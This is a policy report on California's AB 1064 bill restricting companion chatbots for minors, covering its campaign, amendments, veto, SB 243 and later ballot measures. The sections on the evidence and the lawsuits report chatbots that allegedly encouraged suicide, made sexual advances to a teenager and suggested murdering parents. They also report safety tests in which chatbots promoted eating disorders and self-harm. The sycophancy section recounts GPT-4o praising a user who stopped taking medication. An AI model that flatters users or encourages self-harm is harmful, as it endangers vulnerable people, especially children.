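# California's AB 1064 and the campaign to restrict companion chatbots for minors

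## What was AB 1064 meant to prevent, and who campaigned for it?

Assembly Bill 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a 2025 California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that talk like a person and can keep up a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly. Common Sense Media, a San Francisco non-profit known for its ratings of media for children, was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 and signed a narrower law, SB 243, the same day. In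 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which revived much of AB 1064 and is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian boy who died by suicide in April 2025.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for companionship. Replika, an app with more than 30 million users, offers a character that learns about its user and promises an emotional connection. Character.AI, which had over 28 million monthly users in early 2025, offers many characters, most of them made by other users, including film heroes, celebrities, tutors and self-described therapists. Both user figures come from *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing. According to a Washington Post figure cited in the analysis, the average user of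 Character.AI's app talked to its chatbots for 93 minutes a day in September 2024, 18 minutes more than the average TikTok user spent on TikTok.

Much of a companion chatbot's appeal comes from its memory. If a girl mentions an exam, the chatbot can ask her a week later how it went, and the exchange begins to feel like a friendship. A persona with a name and apparent moods strengthens the effect. Minnesota's attorney general concluded in a February 2025 report, which the committee staff quoted, that such design conveys a misleading "humanness" despite on-screen reminders that the chatbot is not real, and that even trained engineers have mistaken chatbots for people.

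Another concern was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis from July, quotes an essay by the researchers Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn that describes a loop in which users who believe the chatbot cares write to it in ways that draw caring replies, which confirm the belief. The researchers feared that people who grow used to a companion with no wants of its own may lose the ability to deal with people who have them. Sycophancy is a more immediate danger to a teenager in distress, for whom agreement may be the worst possible reply. The committee's staff also wrote that companion chatbots can ease loneliness and improve social skills.

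General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can also remember their users, speak warmly and play a part on request. OpenAI reported in 2024 that early testers of its GPT-4o model had used language that suggested a bond with it. Mahari and Pataranutaporn analysed a million ChatGPT conversations and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. A child can therefore have a chatbot companion without installing a companion app. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, made this point to legislators in a fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, warning that companion features regularly appear in products with no social purpose.

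### The evidence from surveys and product tests

The campaign's most quoted number came from a survey of American teenagers that Common Sense Media published in July 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and that over half used one regularly. Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that about one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships. According to the sponsor's fact sheet, roughly a third of users reported negative experiences. That category is broad. It includes discomfort at something a chatbot did, but also the choice to confide a serious matter to AI instead of a person, which some of those teenagers may not have minded.

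Companion use was evidently common among teenagers by 2025, but the fact sheet's 72% counts everyone who had tried a companion even once, so it doesn't measure how many were attached to one. The fact sheet also omits the sample size and the wording of the questions, and the wording matters because other figures are lower. In the Minnesota report, roughly half of teenagers said they used chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, even though "chatbots" should be the wider category. Differences in date and definition probably account for part of the gap. Respondents to the fact sheet's questions may also not have clearly distinguished companions from general AI applications, since seven in ten said they had used the latter, almost the same share as for companions.

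Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers also tested Character.AI, Replika, a companion app called Nomi, and Meta AI, the assistant from the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The sponsor reported that the chatbots easily produced harmful sexual content, stereotypes and dangerous advice. In a press release on the Senate vote, Common Sense Media (2025) added that companion chatbots promoted eating disorders, drug use and self-harm and failed to interrupt suicidal thinking. Such tests are good evidence that safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how often a child who is not testing the product encounters the same behaviour, or what happens to the child afterwards.

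In April 2025, a coalition of industry groups wrote that no study had directly examined whether chatbot use was harming teenagers' mental health. The Assembly committee's staff replied that companion chatbots had already been shown to present "potentially deadly risks of harm", referring largely to two lawsuits against Character.AI.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court. She alleged that the chatbot had made sexual advances to her son and encouraged him to take his own life, and that she had received no warning of his suicidal thoughts. Lawyers for the families argued that Google was also responsible because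 Character.AI's two founders had developed the technology while working there. Google rehired both men in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

The parties agreed to settle before any court decided whether these allegations were true. In January 2026, Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others. One of those suits concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days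 to finalise it or, for good cause, reopen the case.

Adam Raine discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, before his death. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, while AB 1064 was before the State Senate. They claim wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, and allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a further allegation that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it on requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI published a post the day the suit was filed on safeguards it hoped to improve, and has since denied that its product was responsible for the death.

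The Raine case is still open and in its preliminary stages. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with other suits over ChatGPT so that the cases could share discovery and rulings on common legal questions. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13 cases. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) groups them as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The latest step on record came in August 2026, a year after the filing, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

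Campaign material was less careful to separate allegations from findings. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, stated as fact in *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (press release, 8 September 2025) that an AI system had helped Raine plan his suicide. His parents allege this, and OpenAI contests it.

### The people behind the bill

Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, which heard the bill first and passed it 10 to 3. She negotiated the text through six rounds of amendment. In *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a page on her Assembly website, she argued that companies had built these products for profit and released them to children without understanding the risks. According to the same page, chatbots have real value for learning, and the bill would leave that alone.

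Common Sense Media supplied most of the campaign's other material: the survey, the product tests, the briefings for legislative staff and the letters that other groups signed. Its founder and chief executive, James Steyer, was the campaign's main public voice. He argued that the AI industry was repeating social media's "move fast and break things" habits with children's lives at stake, and he took care to call the bill "pro-kid and pro-tech".

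The bereaved families gave the campaign its urgency. Wolffe reported that Raine's parents were among those who spent weeks urging Newsom to back the bill. Garcia's suit reached legislators through the Assembly and Senate committee analyses, which both describe her son's death at length. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines together with the law firm Edelson, also supported the bill, though in April it had offered support only on condition of amendments.

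Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and Common Sense Media wrote jointly to the Senate. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California and Adam Billen of Encode, an AI policy group, issued statements before the Senate vote. Billen stressed that lawmakers had promised not to repeat their mistakes with social media. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics gave the campaign medical backing from April onwards.

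For most of the year this was a small coalition. The July analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee lists six supporting organisations, including the sponsor, and a list from 29 August has seven. By 8 September the official list had 23, and Common Sense Media claimed more than two dozen. Two weeks later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) gave the total as nearly 70, including the California Catholic Conference and the Kids Code Coalition. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also endorsed the bill by then. The Raine lawsuit came just before the fastest growth in support and very likely contributed to it, though a bill nearing its final votes attracts endorsements anyway, and the sponsor was collecting them.

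### How the bill shrank

The bill these groups ended up supporting was much narrower than the one Bauer-Kahan had introduced on 20 February 2025. Contra Costa News' *Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025) describes the main feature of that first version as a standards board, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, to assess and regulate the AI that children use. By April the bill had become a full regulatory scheme modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which bans the most dangerous AI systems and regulates others according to their risk.

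The board proposed in April would have had nine members, three each from the governor, the Senate and the Assembly. By January 2028 it was to write rules for weighing a product's foreseeable harms to children against its benefits and classifying it as prohibited or as high, moderate or low risk. The prohibited level covered any companion chatbot that could foreseeably attempt mental health therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment. It also covered systems that give children social scores or assess their emotions. Software that grades or disciplines pupils counted as high risk, and its developers would have had to assess it before and after release. Independent auditors were to examine products from July 2028. Developers would also have had to give each product a label similar to a nutrition label and enter it in a public registry with summaries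 of audits and incident reports.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, released AB 1064 on 23 May without the board, the risk levels, the audits, the labels or the registry. Common Sense Media and Fairplay wrote that Bauer-Kahan had accepted the cuts because of California's "current fiscal challenges". The sponsor estimated that the amendments together cut the bill's cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. The amended bill banned the harmful products directly, restricted the use of children's personal information to train AI and protected employees who reported violations. The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, and the bill kept a private right of action, which let a child who suffered actual harm sue. The Assembly passed the bill on 2 June by 59 votes to 12.

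Industry groups remained opposed. In *Floor Alert* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and its allies complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that it conflicted with the First Amendment. They also argued that developers gather training data from the public internet in bulk, so nobody can check each item for a child's personal information. This objection had a visible effect, as Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to drop the rules that required consent before developers trained AI on such information. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the 29 August text, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), still lists a ban on knowingly or recklessly using children's information to train the products that the bill covered.

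According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), Bauer-Kahan's August text also had a new definition, which limited companion chatbots to systems that maintain a persona offering companionship or purporting to provide therapy. A week later, on 5 September, she replaced it with a definition based on what a chatbot does, such as remembering earlier conversations, and introduced the "not foreseeably capable" test.

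The same amendments removed the last limit on training data and the whistleblower protections, and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. Common Sense Media said recent changes had cut the bill's cost and limited it to the most urgent harms. The state's Justice Department already estimated its own costs at about $500,000 or less, so focus was probably the more important reason by then. Neither the sponsor nor the Senate's floor analysis gave a separate reason for dropping the whistleblower protections. The changes came so late that the 9 September version of the floor analysis, the Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), still includes Bauer-Kahan's promise of consent rules for training data and the industry's attack on them, although the bill no longer contained those rules.

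The Senate passed the bill on 10 September by 31 votes to 6. Because the Senate had amended it, the bill had to return to the Assembly, which accepted the changes the next day by 60 votes to 8. The legislature sent it to Newsom on 23 September, according to the action history in Plural Policy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025).

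## Would AB 1064 have shut minors out of chatbots altogether?

Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing AB 1064 was that it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. The technology industry had told him the same. The bill contained no such ban, so the question is whether its definition of a companion chatbot and its safety test would have left companies any sensible choice but to bar minors.

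### What the final bill prohibited

The final text, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, covered generative AI systems that simulate "a sustained humanlike relationship" with a user. A system counted as a companion chatbot only if it did all of the following:

- retained information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged
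- asked emotional questions that the user had not prompted
- kept up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The bill exempted customer service systems, businesses' internal tools, and any system "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. The word "solely" meant that an assistant sold for many tasks would not have qualified for the last exemption, even if its users did a lot of research with it. Tosney's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the Assembly staff's analysis of the final bill, states that the definition expressly includes general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships, and gives the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used as an example. Both sides therefore agreed that the bill could apply to general-purpose chatbots.

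An operator could not make a companion chatbot available to a Californian under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
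- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the guardrails against the other five.

Until the end of 2026, these rules would have protected only users whom the operator actually knew to be children. From 1 January 2027, the operator would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. In practice, the operator would have needed some way to establish or estimate users' ages, known as age assurance, though the bill did not prescribe a method. Bauer-Kahan took this two-stage rule from SB 976, a 2024 California law on addictive social media feeds.

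Offering the product was itself the violation, so the attorney general could have sought the $25,000 penalty without showing that any child had been harmed. A child who had suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for actual and punitive damages. The bill did not specify whether violations would be counted by product, child or conversation. A company with one product and a million young users could have faced a penalty of $25,000 if they were counted by product, or $25 billion if they were counted by child.

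### The industry's case

On 19 September 2025, five business groups (CCIA, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California) asked Newsom to veto the bill. In a joint letter, they argued that its definition might cover effectively all chatbots, because nearly every chatbot retains some context and most will discuss personal matters if the user raises them (CCIA, 2025). The bill did not define "emotion-based" questions, so the term might have covered a chatbot asking whether the user needed anything, or prompting a child to keep a journal about their moods, a practice mental health professionals often recommend.

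The groups' other main complaint was that the prohibited behaviours depend on context. In arguments that the Assembly staff reprinted, they pointed out that weight-loss tips which help most people could encourage someone with an eating disorder, and that a model would not know of the disorder unless the user disclosed it. They also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa Claus is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die, if it may not put the child's wishes ahead of factual accuracy. They argued that this uncertainty, together with heavy penalties and private lawsuits, would lead companies to exclude everyone under 18, and that Californian pupils would then lose customised tutors and tools for translation and language learning.

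In the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), CCIA's Megan Stokes also objected to AB 1064's age limit because it set the same rule for teenagers and small children, whereas many technology laws elsewhere treat them differently.

Parts of the joint letter were careless. It objected to wording about "developers" and products "intended to be used" by children, which is not in the final text. It also warned that companies would be liable because some children will foreseeably lie about their age, but the final bill applied foreseeability to the chatbot's behaviour and judged age by what the operator knew or had reasonably determined. The letter's estimate that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue depends on the bill effectively banning most practical uses of AI in the state, or restricting them to a tiny share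 of users. That result would not follow from any of the letter's legal arguments, even if they were correct.

The constitutional objection was more serious. The groups compared the bill to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2011. NetChoice, another trade association, also requested a veto and raised free expression in a letter about five bills, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025). Recent rulings were mixed. According to the Daily Journal, a federal judge had just struck down two California laws on AI deepfakes, while a federal appeals court had declined to block the age-verification rules in SB 976. Because of the veto, no court considered AB 1064.

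### A pupil who asks about her weight

A 16-year-old might use a general-purpose assistant with memory for her homework, on an account that shows her date of birth. While she asks only about chemistry, the assistant remembers her, but their dialogue does not concern personal matters. If she then mentions that she wants to lose weight, and the assistant asks how she feels about her body and asks again a week later, it has arguably done everything in the bill's definition of a companion chatbot with this user.

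The bill left unclear whether one student who moved from asking about chemistry to discussing personal problems would make the whole system a companion chatbot. A cautious operator would have assumed so, because it couldn't predict which students would do this.

Suppose the assistant advises a girl to eat regular meals and talk to a doctor. On any sensible reading, that does not encourage disordered eating, and the industry's worry about users with undisclosed disorders looks overstated here. But a good answer would not have made the assistant lawful, because the bill's test was what the chatbot was foreseeably capable of. Fifty messages later, or on another day, the same assistant might praise her for skipping lunch. If she described low moods and it suggested exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, it might also have been offering unsupervised therapy, a term the bill did not define.

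### Could any model be "not foreseeably capable"?

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Training and filters make harmful answers rarer but can't rule them out. If an assistant encouraged disordered eating in one of every million conversations with minors, and minors held five million conversations with it a day, its operator could foresee about five failures daily. Read literally, AB 1064 would have barred the operator from offering that assistant to children as long as it met the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

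A court might have read the bill more leniently, because foreseeability in negligence law usually concerns the risks that a reasonable person would anticipate. A judge could have decided that a well-tested chatbot that fails only under elaborate manipulation is not "foreseeably" capable of failing. Little in the text supported this reading. The bill set no tolerable failure rate and, unlike the 2026 law with its "reasonable measures" standard, offered no defence to operators who had taken reasonable precautions. Its findings also stated that safeguards weaken in long conversations and that industry statements had confirmed this, which a plaintiff could have quoted to show that the failures were foreseeable.

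Sycophancy would probably have been the hardest behaviour to rule out. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the model had become too flattering. When one user reported stopping their medication and having a spiritual awakening, the chatbot said it was proud of them. Assembly staff summarised the bill as banning "excessive sycophancy", but the word "excessive" was not in the bill. Even the Santa Claus example holds under the bill's literal wording, although a family could not have sued without actual harm and an attorney general would have been unlikely to bring the case.

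In all likelihood, no general-purpose model available in 2025 could have passed the literal test. On this point the industry was right.

### Removing a feature for minors

Operators could also comply by offering a chatbot that lacked one of the three features in the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, because the six prohibitions applied only to chatbots with all three. People who warned of a total ban mostly left this out.

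Memory is the easiest feature to remove reliably, because it depends on stored records and an operator can switch it off for minors' accounts. Deleting memory between conversations would probably have been enough, since the bill distinguished "prior interactions" from "the interaction" that they help to personalise. That is milder than the joint letter's exception for chatbots "explicitly configured to retain no context", which might suggest that a chatbot would also have to forget earlier messages in the same conversation, making it useless for homework.

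An operator could instead have instructed the model not to ask unprompted emotional questions. The model would sometimes have asked one anyway, but an occasional lapse would have mattered less because the definition depended on what a system did and didn't include the stricter "foreseeably capable" test.

The 16-year-old could therefore have kept an assistant that stored no memory of her between conversations. It would have been a worse tutor, and she would also have lost the bill's protection, because an assistant without memory could have encouraged her to starve herself without violating AB 1064.

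Supporters replied that useful products would have remained lawful. In Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, Bauer-Kahan said the bill "would have still allowed for educational tools for children". The sponsor's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, likewise described limits only on chatbots that lacked guardrails. This reply is convincing for dedicated educational tools. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, complained in *Don't Let AB 1064 Stifle Innovation in Tech* that the bill ignored the benefits of chatbots that detect a pupil's frustration and adjust the lesson. A mathematics tutor could do that without sustaining a dialogue about the pupil's private life. Programs that look for early signs of dyslexia, which the industry also claimed were at risk, would have been even further from the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

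The reply is weaker for general-purpose assistants, whose operators would have had to remove a feature or exclude minors. Removing memory would probably cost them less than losing millions of teenage users. Still, a company worried about punitive damages and unsure how courts would read the definition might have preferred to exclude minors, at least until the first rulings.

### The lobbying

Industry groups outspent the bill's supporters, but the public figures do not show how much either side spent on AB 1064 itself. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reviewed state filings for the first half of 2025, all of which covered many bills:

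| Group | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |

The advertising was fairly cheap. Over three months, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads about Californian politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, claiming, for example, that it would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, launched a broader campaign in August for "pro-growth" AI regulation.

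CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) found that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials in 2025 and Google more than $3.5 million, on all issues. OpenAI spent over $155,000 and Anthropic over $200,000. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reported that Meta and Google both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on, and that their spending rose sharply in the second half of the year. Bauer-Kahan claimed that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, but the newspaper found that figure hard to verify.

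*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), by the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Technology companies spent millions in Sacramento that year, but the published totals do not show that millions went on this bill. The $2.5 million that Tech Oversight California said the industry had spent in the first six months of the session also covers more than this bill. Newsday (2025) reported it as spending against the year's AI bills, while *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) gave the same sum for technology companies' lobbying in Sacramento generally.

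### The veto

Newsom wrote in his veto message that he strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal and found the behaviour she was targeting "abhorrent". But he objected that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that adolescents must learn how AI works and how to check its output for bias and misinformation, and that they can't do so if the law keeps them from using it.

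Newsom's warning of a ban was reasonable as a statement about risk, given how hard the safety test would have been to pass. But he then wrote about "preventing their use of these tools altogether", as though the ban were certain. He did not identify the clause that worried him or discuss whether companies could have removed a feature for minors. Axios asked his office what changes would satisfy him and got no reply.

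Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech", according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). TechNet praised the veto for protecting pupils' access to AI learning tools. The legislature did not override the veto, although both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority an override requires.

Newsom promised to work with legislators the next year on a bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI in a safe and "age-appropriate" way. AB 1064's supporters filed a ballot initiative rather than rely on that promise.

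### What Newsom signed instead

SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, leaves companion chatbots available to minors and regulates how companies run them. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI when a reasonable person might be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They must also keep a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

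AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* lists further duties for operators when they know a user is a minor. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reports on crisis referrals begin on 1 July 2027, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

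| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No companion chatbot for minors unless "not foreseeably capable" of six behaviours | Notices, crisis protocols and annual reports |
| People protected | Under-18s | All users, with extra duties towards minors |
| Knowledge of age | Actual knowledge at first; from 2027, a child unless reasonably determined otherwise | Extra duties only where the operator knows the user is a minor |
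| Main harms covered | Self-harm, violence, drugs, disordered eating, unsupervised therapy, crime, sexual content, sycophancy | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for minors |
| Private lawsuits | Children who suffer actual harm; actual and punitive damages | Anyone with an "injury in fact"; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The 16-year-old's question about her weight would not trigger SB 243's crisis protocol, which covers suicide and self-harm. It is also unclear how far the law applies to the assistant she was using. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned of continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products, and TechNet objected that SB 243's definition still included them.

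Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote, after late amendments removed its independent audits and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. The paediatricians feared that such a weak law would mislead parents into thinking their children were safe. Steyer called it "basically a Nothing Burger". Other critics objected to the knowledge requirement because a company that doesn't check its users' ages can more easily claim not to know them.

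Much of the industry moved the other way, toward supporting SB 243. CCIA (2025) praised the bill for setting safety standards without "an overbroad ban on AI products", and the Chamber of Progress also came to prefer it to AB 1064. OpenAI welcomed Newsom's decision to sign it. TechNet still had reservations, and the American Innovators Network asked him to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies could not afford.

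Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had each supported the other's bill and hoped Newsom would sign both. The two laws could have operated together, so signing SB 243 did not require him to veto AB 1064.

### Character.AI's own bar on minors

On 29 October 2025, about two weeks after the veto of AB 1064, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. SB 243 did not require this, but the company was facing the Garcia suit and others like it.

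The announcement shows that a company whose main product was companionship could choose to exclude minors without a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI or Google would have responded to AB 1064, because companionship is only one use of their assistants and they could have removed a feature instead of excluding minors. It also doesn't show whether a companion chatbot can be made safe for teenagers, since Character.AI may have found it cheaper to exclude them than to try.

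## Why did the campaign turn to a ballot initiative, and why did it stop?

About a week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media's James Steyer filed the California Kids AI Safety Act as a ballot initiative. An initiative becomes law if a majority of voters approve it, so it doesn't need the legislature's votes or the governor's signature. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, Steyer's text reused much of the vetoed bill's language.

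According to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, a proposed statute needed 546,651 valid signatures (5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor) to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. The state had to verify the signatures by 25 June.

Steyer had some reason to expect success. He cited his group's polling, which found that Californians of every party overwhelmingly wanted stronger AI protections for children. In another survey, cited by MultiState, 72% to 79% of respondents wanted AI companies held liable for various kinds of chatbot advice. But such support can shrink during an expensive campaign. In 2020, according to CalMatters, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from a state employment law.

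Initiatives are also inflexible. Voters must accept or reject the text that sponsors circulated for signatures, and the legislature cannot amend a voter-approved statute without voters' approval unless the statute allows it.

### Three measures in three months

Steyer's measure went well beyond the final version of AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children any AI product that posed an "unacceptable risk", including companion chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour and systems that collected children's biometric data or assessed their emotions outside a limited medical context (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025). It would also have restored the risk levels, independent audits and public database that AB 1064 had lost in May 2025, and required schools to ban pupils' internet-enabled devices during school time. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which estimates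 the cost of initiatives for the state, said the measure could cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. It also noted that some companies might restrict use by under-18s, which was Newsom's reason for vetoing AB 1064.

OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, responded with its own initiative on 5 December. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, written by OpenAI's lawyer (Hiltachk, 2025), copied SB 243's definitions, duties and private right of action almost word for word. Newsom had already signed SB 243, which was due to take effect in less than four weeks, so OpenAI's measure would have given children almost no new protection. But it would have made SB 243 harder to change, because amendments would have needed two-thirds of each house. It also provided that if voters approved both OpenAI's measure and Steyer's, only the one with more votes would take effect. Critics called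 the filing a manipulative attempt to thwart stronger rules. That seems fair, given how little else the measure contained, although CalMatters reports that Steyer's initiative had a similar clause about competing measures.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media said it had written the text, but OpenAI's lawyers filed it as an amendment to OpenAI's December initiative. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) covers most consumer chatbots that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they act as companions. It would therefore have applied to a 16-year-old's homework assistant even if the operator had switched off its memory. Switching off the memory would have taken the same assistant outside AB 1064.

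| | Common Sense Media, October 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | No companion chatbots for minors if capable of listed harmful behaviour | SB 243's crisis protocol and limits on sexual content | Reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders or dangerous stunts, among other things; crisis protocol |
| Age assurance | No age-estimation duty in the state's official summary | Extra duties only where the operator knows the user is a minor | Operators must estimate age, and apply default safeguards if they can't |
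| Audits | Independent audits, with summaries in a public database | None; annual reports on crisis referrals | Annual independent audits; full reports confidential |
| Data and advertising | Consent before selling or sharing minors' data; ad targeting at children treated as high risk | No rules | Parental consent before selling or sharing minors' data; ban on some targeted advertising |
| Enforcement | State penalties of $25,000 per violation; lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm | Private lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general only for the new duties; up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful or involving false information |

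### What Common Sense Media traded away

Common Sense Media gave up the central rule of its campaign, a ban on offering minors companion chatbots capable of listed harms. The joint measure instead let companies offer these chatbots if they took reasonable steps to limit the risks. The group also dropped the school device ban and its proposed damages for injured children, which could have reached three times a child's actual losses. The joint measure kept the private right of action in SB 243, but only for breaches of SB 243's original rules.

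In return, the group removed a competing measure from the ballot and gained the support of a wealthy company that might otherwise have funded the opposition. It also gained wider coverage of general-purpose chatbots, mandatory age estimation, and parental controls, including control over a chatbot's memory and the use of a child's data for training. The looser safety standard also largely met Newsom's objection to AB 1064, because an operator could comply without excluding minors or ensuring that its chatbot could never fail.

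In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was essential to OpenAI's "societal license" to operate. At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against the Raine suit and several others over ChatGPT.

The sponsors' publicity made the agreement sound stricter than it was. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the measure would prevent AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The filed text would still have let a chatbot play a 13-year-old's boyfriend in some cases, because it required reasonable measures against romantic role-play only if the role-play involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct, or materially interfered with real-world relationships.

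The promised ban on "child-targeted advertising" was also narrower than it sounded. The text used the definition from California's privacy law of cross-context behavioural advertising, which means ads based on people's activity across different companies' services. The ban probably didn't cover ads based on what a child had told the chatbot.

### A statute, not a constitutional amendment

The joint measure needed 546,651 signatures because it was a proposed statute. The filed text amends only the Business and Professions Code, the state's official ballot title calls it an "initiative statute", and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) describes it as a "proposed statutory initiative". CalMatters incorrectly reported that the measure would amend the state constitution and needed 874,641 signatures, which is 8% of the votes cast for governor and the threshold for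 a constitutional amendment.

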